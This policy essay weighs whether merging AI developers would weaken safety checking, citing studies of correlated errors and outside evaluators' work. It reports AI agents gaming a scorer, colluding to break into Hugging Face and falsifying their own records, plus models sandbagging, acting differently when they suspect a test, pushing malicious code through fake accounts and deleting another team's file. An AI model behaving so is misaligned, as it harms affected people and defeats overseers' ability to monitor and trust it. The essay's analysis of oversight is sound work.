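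Merging the American developers would remove domestic competition as a reason for such decisions, but the fear of a foreign competitor would remain. Officials would also lose the domestic rivals who could test the merged program's models or complain about a missing report. Foreign developers could in theory do this instead, but they would need access to the models, and a government that considered its AI program vital to national security would be unlikely to grant it.

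## Do rival developers make the same mistakes?

Merging AI companies would do little to weaken error checking if their staff all overlook the same flaws, because no competitor would have found those flaws anyway. If they overlook different flaws, an appointed board would have to catch many more of the errors that competitors would otherwise have found.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *q* of the serious flaws in a model, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, a miss by one checker tells you nothing about the other. If *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same flaws. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

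*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

If two rival developers each miss a fraction *q* of flaws and their errors are unrelated, both will miss *q*² of the flaws. Any shared misses beyond that come from blind spots they have in common. The table uses invented figures in which each rival misses 40 percent of flaws.

| Correlation between the rivals' misses | Flaws that both miss | Share of one rival's misses that the other catches |
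|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 12% |

Now suppose that officials replace both rivals with one board that misses only 30 percent, less than either rival. At a correlation of 0.5, the two rivals together still do slightly better than the board, but at 0.8 they do worse. The break-even point is about 0.58. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an official can't judge a merger just by asking whether the board is better than each company.

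### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some wanted to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote settles any disagreement. The calculations behind it relied on the assumption that the programs would fail independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

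Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program for a simple missile defense system, using radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked independently, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

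Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. The gap was far too large to be chance, so Knight and Leveson concluded that the failures were not independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them.

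About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults tended to be more obscure. A typical fault found in only one program was a wrong list index, but four students made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails on a computer that rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove individual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If that holds for AI, the flaws that a developer's own tests miss are the ones its rivals are most likely to share.

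The programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment were short and all solved the same problem, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year of professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The original paper concludes only that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

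In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several developers in place of the students. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many had made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Of the 158 pairs of programs by different agents in which both had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

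A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173.

A vote only works if most of the programs are right, but a single rival that notices a flaw can expose it. The results look much better by that standard, because 27 programs in the 2026 experiment never failed, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex. The other developers could have discovered their mistake by comparing their results with Codex's and working out who was right.

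### How often language models err together

Most measurements on language models use multiple-choice questions, because researchers know the right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

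After Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy and other features, having the same developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Most of the resemblance between models would therefore exist with or without a merger. This weakens the case for rivals, but it doesn't give a value for *r*, because Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong.

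They also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, measuring agreement beyond what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. It compared each model only with models from other developers, so the trend doesn't come from companies building new models from their old ones. If the trend continues, rivals will become less useful as checks just as their models become more dangerous.

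Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) come closest to measuring *r* for recent frontier models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation and a miss rate of 8 percent, the formula predicts that two models will both be wrong on 4.8 percent of pairs, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were unrelated. The measured rate was similar, at 7.7 times chance.

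On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the three models were right only 71 percent of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. That correlation is close to the break-even point of 0.58 in the invented example, so it isn't evidence for either rivals or a board. As in the earlier study, it mattered little whether the models came from different developers. Frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on the first set of pairs, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

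Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. By a standard approximation, *n* checkers with correlation *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that number stays below two however many checkers there are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) finds that 32 models supply only about two independent votes on whether an answer is right.

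Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. For contrast, Spiro cites other research that puts typical correlations among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The models are old by now, and the method exaggerates how alike they are, because when an unlikely event happens, any two sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction even if they reasoned differently.

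It may be possible to predict which models will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used file compression to compare each pair of models' answers. Texts with similar patterns compress well together. Models whose texts had less in common by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22, after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning), but it ran in the same direction on all ten. The most different pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

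### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Two checkers can miss the same flaws because some flaws are hard to find. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and each checker misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70 percent. Each checker then misses 40 percent overall. Even if the checkers have nothing else in common, both will miss 25 percent of flaws, rather than the 16 percent expected if their misses were independent, and *r*, the correlation between their misses, is about 0.38.

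In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, adding an estimate of each question's difficulty to the baseline. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement, so a measured correlation always depends partly on what the researcher chose to count as independent.

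But this correction can hide real blind spots, because researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from the models' mistakes. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, any question that all of them missed looked hard, and the correlation vanished. It came back as they added models from other developers. They can't tell whether the leaderboard models lack shared blind spots or are so alike that the blind spots don't show. The overseer of a consolidated program would have the same difficulty, because with only the program's own models to study, they couldn't easily tell a hard problem from one that another developer's models would have solved easily.

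Knight and Leveson pointed out that, for practical purposes, it doesn't matter why two programs fail together, only that they do. Likewise, the chance that a flaw gets past two checkers depends on how often they fail together, whatever the reason. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. A board will probably miss a flaw that is hard for everyone to find, but it might catch one that the companies miss because they share a misconception. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, measured by the errors of small open models, the correlation between frontier models' errors hardly changed. General difficulty therefore doesn't explain much of the correlation, although some questions may be tricky mainly for strong models.

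### From models to research teams

All the measurements on language models compare the models' answers. But when rival developers check each other, people decide what to test and which results to worry about, and there is much less evidence on how alike those decisions are. Two companies with nearly identical models could still find each other's flaws if one runs a test the other never thought of, while two with very different models could both skip the same test.

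In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities wrote programs separately. Being at different universities gave them little protection against making the same mistakes, since in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both. However, the students were not looking for flaws in anyone else's programs. The US nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer comparison because they check each other's designs, using different computer codes.

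The 2025 cross-tests between Anthropic and OpenAI gave mixed evidence. The tutoring test exposed different weaknesses in the two companies' models, but both companies had released a model that tended to agree with delusional users. Researchers also move between companies, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two shared some habits of thought from the start.

Goel and colleagues mention an example from safety research. One group proposed making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, as a complement to training them to refuse dangerous requests. Another group later found that the two methods work in much the same way. A developer that used both might think it had two independent safeguards when it had something closer to one.

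### Would a board be any different?

An oversight board would draw on much the same pool of experts as the project. Many of those the project had not already drafted would have worked at the same labs or read the same research, so they might have the same blind spots as the builders.

The board's overall miss rate is also misleading, because the flaws that matter are the ones the builders have already missed. If the builders miss 40 percent of flaws, the board misses 30 percent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the board would miss about 58 percent of the flaws that the builders missed. Rivals face the same problem, but a rival that trains its own model has at least made its own decisions, while a board that reviews the builders' safety case starts from the builders' decisions.

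The board would probably use AI models to review the evidence, and perhaps to judge safety research. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company. When a judge and the model under review make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. In a consolidated program, the strongest judge available would be the program's own model or a close relative.

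The board could use weaker models from outside instead. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and small open ones. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that when one frontier model picks the wrong answer, a frontier model from another company would pick the right one about 52 percent of the time, and a small open model about 57 percent. But the small model would also raise nearly five false alarms for every error it caught, compared with about one for the frontier model. A useful checker therefore has to be accurate as well as independent.

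Officials have one advantage over a market because they can choose checkers for being different. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* reports that panels became more accurate and more independent when models ranked 15th to 32nd for accuracy replaced some of the top six, because the strongest models duplicated each other. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers also plan for variety by working out how several parts could fail together and changing the design to prevent it. An authority could likewise choose experts for its board who never worked at the labs or who have a record of disagreeing with them.

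### Checkers who rely on each other

So far the calculations have assumed that each checker works equally hard no matter how many others there are. Scott Sagan questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Norman (2004) summarizes Sagan's reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*. The guards may share a weakness, each may relax because the others are there, and people who feel safer may take more risks. Norman also cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it, and Norman guesses that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them.

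Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines the numbers behind the argument that guards relax when others are added. Sagan's model starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering it by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

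| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under Bunn's milder assumptions, extra guards nearly always help or do little damage. Bunn thinks a proportional cut is more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, but stresses that no public data could settle the matter. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a guard force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for Sagan's worries about shared weaknesses and relaxing, but not for his worry about taking more risks. The question remains open, because a simulation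 only works out the consequences of its assumptions.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design is exposed to this problem because each of its several layers of checkers could reasonably assume that another had questioned the sandbagged scores. Rival developers have less reason to rely on others to check, because a company gains most from finding a flaw that everyone else has missed. However, they may not check at all, since it isn't their job.

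Extra checkers can also make each other more effective. Bunn cites nuclear plant guards who said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, but who might stay if there were more guards. A board member with doubts about a model may similarly find it easier to object when a colleague agrees.

Bunn proposed collecting evidence by having people independent of the guards design mock attacks on guarded sites. An AI program could do something similar by planting known flaws in its models and recording which checkers find each one. Officials could then measure *q* and *r*, at least for the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of.

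## What have outside evaluators of AI developers found?

AI companies already let a few outside groups check their work, and these groups are the closest thing in AI to an appointed oversight body. Their record gives some idea of what such a body could find in a consolidated program, though they have worked only in an industry with several developers.

### Who they are and who lets them in

Two of the evaluators belong to governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before release and publishes some of its findings. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Chris Fall will be the center's new director. Much less is public about American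 testing. In *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), The Information reported that officials would not release details of the government's framework for testing models.

The other evaluators are private. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment from AI developers for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research specializes in testing AI models for scheming. No public authority appointed either group, so each sees only what a developer agrees to show it, and the developer usually has some say over what the group publishes.

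OpenAI has invited outside testers since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. But most outside tests came shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, and that the danger also depends on the company's monitoring, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone.

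Outside evaluators' access improved in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning, which none of them would have let the other three do.

### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give embedded assessors ongoing access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research organizations that build tools for studying how models behave and what happens inside them.

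| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months (Apollo Research); six weeks (Transluce) |
| Access | Like an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, records and staff, within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
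| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |

News coverage, including Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), highlighted the absence of a veto. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, cautions that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

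OpenAI's terms vary by evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their developer's controls during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI cannot redact a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavorable. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more of a contractor than an overseer.

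Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which customers and competitors can't test either. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's management will see all the findings.

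Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge but credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. It is too early to say how much influence the findings will have at OpenAI.

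### What developers had missed or not said

Some of the best results so far come from attacks on the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. METR had one person attack Anthropic's systems for three weeks in early 2026, and that person found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities. Both exercises took strikingly little outside effort, given that the companies employ many specialists in this area. A competitor could not have found these flaws, because the companies use their monitoring systems only internally.

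METR has also found faults in developers' arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of its models automating AI research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes in response, though no veto forced it to, and METR updated its review to reflect them.

The next disagreement was over Anthropic's public report, which in August put the speedup its researchers were getting from AI at less than double. METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, but that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative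 than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's researchers had noticed the doubt and included it in their private report. They left it out of the public one, so only somebody who could compare the two would have known it was missing.

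Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still free to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list much of what was missing. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give it the full report. White (2026) accepts in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that withholding this evidence makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

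Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. A merger would remove that concern about American companies, but officials would worry at least as much about foreign developers, and they could classify the evidence.

### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. Many found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a Redwood researcher to investigate, and they spent six days in its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack.

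The agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify cheats, and they put a huge effort into deceiving it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

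OpenAI had already found part of the problem in early July, when the agents' traffic caused an outage. Staff paused several tests, investigated and wiped the agents' messages. They restarted the experiments on July 7, and by the next day the agents were communicating again.

Testing models before release would probably not have prevented this. METR and Apollo Research had assessed one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

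For anyone designing an oversight body, the most useful part of the investigation is how METR checked whether it was seeing enough. OpenAI first supplied about 280 transcripts of agents' work, mostly chosen by searching for signs of a break-in. METR took a random sample of the agents' messages and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. For most of the messages about the attack, they did not. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that METR had roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

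OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, an important fact the investigators had missed before. METR found such falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts, always on a small scale.

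An overseer who had accepted the first batch would have written a report in good faith based on less than a third of the evidence. METR's sampling method would work just as well in a government program, but it depended on OpenAI's willingness to supply the rest of the evidence. A legal right to the records would be safer.

The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the attackers, which made correlated errors an acute problem. Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose work it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to somebody else's code, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it.

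OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It agreed to seven questions covering events up to July 13, although the agents compromised more of its systems after that date. METR was not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Even an evaluator with honest staff can't easily avoid that pressure if it depends on invitations.

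### When models suspect a test

UK AISI's pre-release tests show that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

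A test is only informative if the model would behave the same way when it isn't being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. An evaluator who saw only the 7 percent would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of nearly five. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on a single scenario.

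The 96 percent figure is not conclusive, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96 percent, the thought wouldn't help the model tell tests from ordinary work, and its behavior in tests might still be a fair guide.

Anthropic's own researchers made a narrower measurement, using tools that read a model's internal activity. They found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43 percent of test conversations, and that Opus 5.5 did so in 36 percent. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no indication of how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the models behaved better or worse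 than they otherwise would have.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They found similar behavior in other companies' models. Newer Claude models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better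 training or from the models noticing the test. A board reading a safety case would struggle to settle a question that two expert teams can't.

This problem affects rivals and appointed testers alike, because both put models in artificial situations. In the sandbagging example, a second tester doesn't help much if the model recognizes the second test too. Both kinds of checker can partly get around this. Embedded assessors can study records of a model's real work inside the company, as Apollo Research plans to do at OpenAI. A competitive market has millions of customers who aren't testing anything, and their complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery. A consolidated program that kept its best model for internal use would still have records to study, but it would have no customers to report problems.

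### Will staff talk to evaluators?

Evaluators learn a lot from conversations. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three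 said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell whether the company's or the researchers' account is right, but either one gives OpenAI's remaining staff a reason to be careful. An employee could lose their job for misjudging what counts as sensitive if the company is right, or for doing the job too well if the researchers are. Nobody has measured whether staff have become more guarded.

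The terms OpenAI agreed to five weeks later make conversations with employees less useful as evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying that it can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects the company from rumors and mistakes, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions for the assessors unacceptable.

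The three researchers could at least look for similar work at another developer. Staff of a consolidated program would not have that option and might face prosecution if the information was classified.

### Can AI help a board judge safety research?

METR's experience suggests that any oversight body will need AI to get through the evidence. A safety board would also have to judge plans and arguments, where nobody can look up the right answer. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this skill in *TASTE* (2026) by asking models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

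With only 92 pairs, coin flips would reach 60 percent about one time in 25, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. The frontier models discussed earlier were right on more than 90 percent of pairs when the correct choice was known, but they seem to be much worse at choosing between research ideas.

Suppose a board member who is right 77 percent of the time consults a model that is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the board member is right about 69 percent of the time, so deferring to the model would usually be a mistake. The model could still help by prompting the board to look again, as long as the board didn't treat its answer as final.

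Newer models may not solve this. Sarah Wang repeated the test on three of them in November, and two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). These models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Research judgment is harder to train because feedback is slow and experts disagree, as the human score of 77 percent indicates. A board could reasonably use AI to search records and check calculations, but for now it would have to do most of the judging itself.

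### What evaluators borrow from competition

Outside evaluators rely on the competitive industry around them for staff, among other things, and a merger would disrupt this. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. But the same community includes some people who know how frontier models work and have no stake in the company under review, and few of them would remain after a merger.

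Evaluators also learn by moving between developers. METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring system before it helped attack OpenAI's, and AISI could check whether other companies' models behaved like Mythos 5. If the developers merged, evaluators could no longer make such comparisons and would have fewer models to use as assistants. OpenAI's investigators could in principle have used another company's model to read the transcripts, if OpenAI had allowed it.

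Competition between developers has also helped evaluators gain access. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, and OpenAI signed its four agreements a month after Anthropic let METR in. No law required either company to do so. Mowshowitz could compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's and complain that they fell short. Having several developers also gives METR some protection, because a company that expelled it after a critical report would look worse than its competitors, and METR would still have other developers to study. The overseer of a consolidated program would need its access written into law, since no competitor would put pressure on the program to grant it.

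## Can a board see enough of a program that has no rival?

A law could give a safety board the right to read a consolidated program's records and question its staff, which would let the board see far more than any rival developer sees today. Information asymmetry would still be a problem because the program may hide facts, and the board may not understand everything it sees.

Better access helps a board learn facts that a program keeps private. METR learned that Anthropic's researchers had doubts about their published estimate only because it could read the private version. Access helps much less when the facts are hard to interpret. In the sandbagging example, the board and the program both have the correct scores, but neither knows that the model failed on purpose.

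Evaluators have the same trouble with their own results. NIST, the US government's standards agency, searched records of past evaluations for cases of AI agents cheating, for example by finding information the test's designers hadn't meant them to have. It warns that its figures reflect what its search tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behavior. A board given such a figure would want to know whether it was high or low, and the easiest way to find out is to compare it with another developer's.

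### Why one result is hard to read

Andrei Shleifer (1985) modeled that idea in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*. A regulator oversees several companies, each with a monopoly in its own area, and one of them reports high costs. Its area may be expensive to serve, or its managers may be wasteful, and the regulator can't tell which. If the regulator lets every company charge whatever it spends, none has much reason to economize. Shleifer's regulator instead bases each company's price on the average cost of the others. A wasteful company then loses money, and an efficient one keeps what it saves. The regulator doesn't need to know how to run the business.

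In its simplest form, the argument needs only one equation:

*observed result* = *difficulty of the task* + *the program's own shortfall*

Difficulty here means the result that the best possible work would produce with current methods, so the shortfall can't be less than zero. Suppose a program's model cheats on 8 percent of its tasks. The shortfall is zero if nobody could do better, but 7 points if a careful developer could get the rate down to 1 percent. The board can't tell from the 8 percent figure alone how much is due to difficulty and how much is shortfall.

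If a second developer attempts the same task, the board can subtract one result from the other. The task's difficulty affects both results equally, so it cancels out and leaves the difference between the two developers' shortfalls. With several developers, the best result also sets an upper limit on how difficult the task can be.

Comparing developers won't reveal a weakness they all share, though, because the comparison cancels it out along with the difficulty of the work. The board can learn how far a program is behind the best of its peers, but not how far the best is behind what would be possible. Shleifer's regulator has the same problem if the companies agree to be wasteful.

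### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published numbers well suited to this exercise. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

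OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. It also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

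Suppose Google ran the only program and its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. The table shows what a board that trusts the test could conclude about the shortfall behind that figure.

| Results the board can compare | Shortfall in Neon's 8.0% |
|---|---|
| Neon alone | Anything from 0 to 8.0 points |
| Neon and two other Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | Still anything from 0 to 8.0 points |
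| Those three and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Between 7.2 and 8.0 points |

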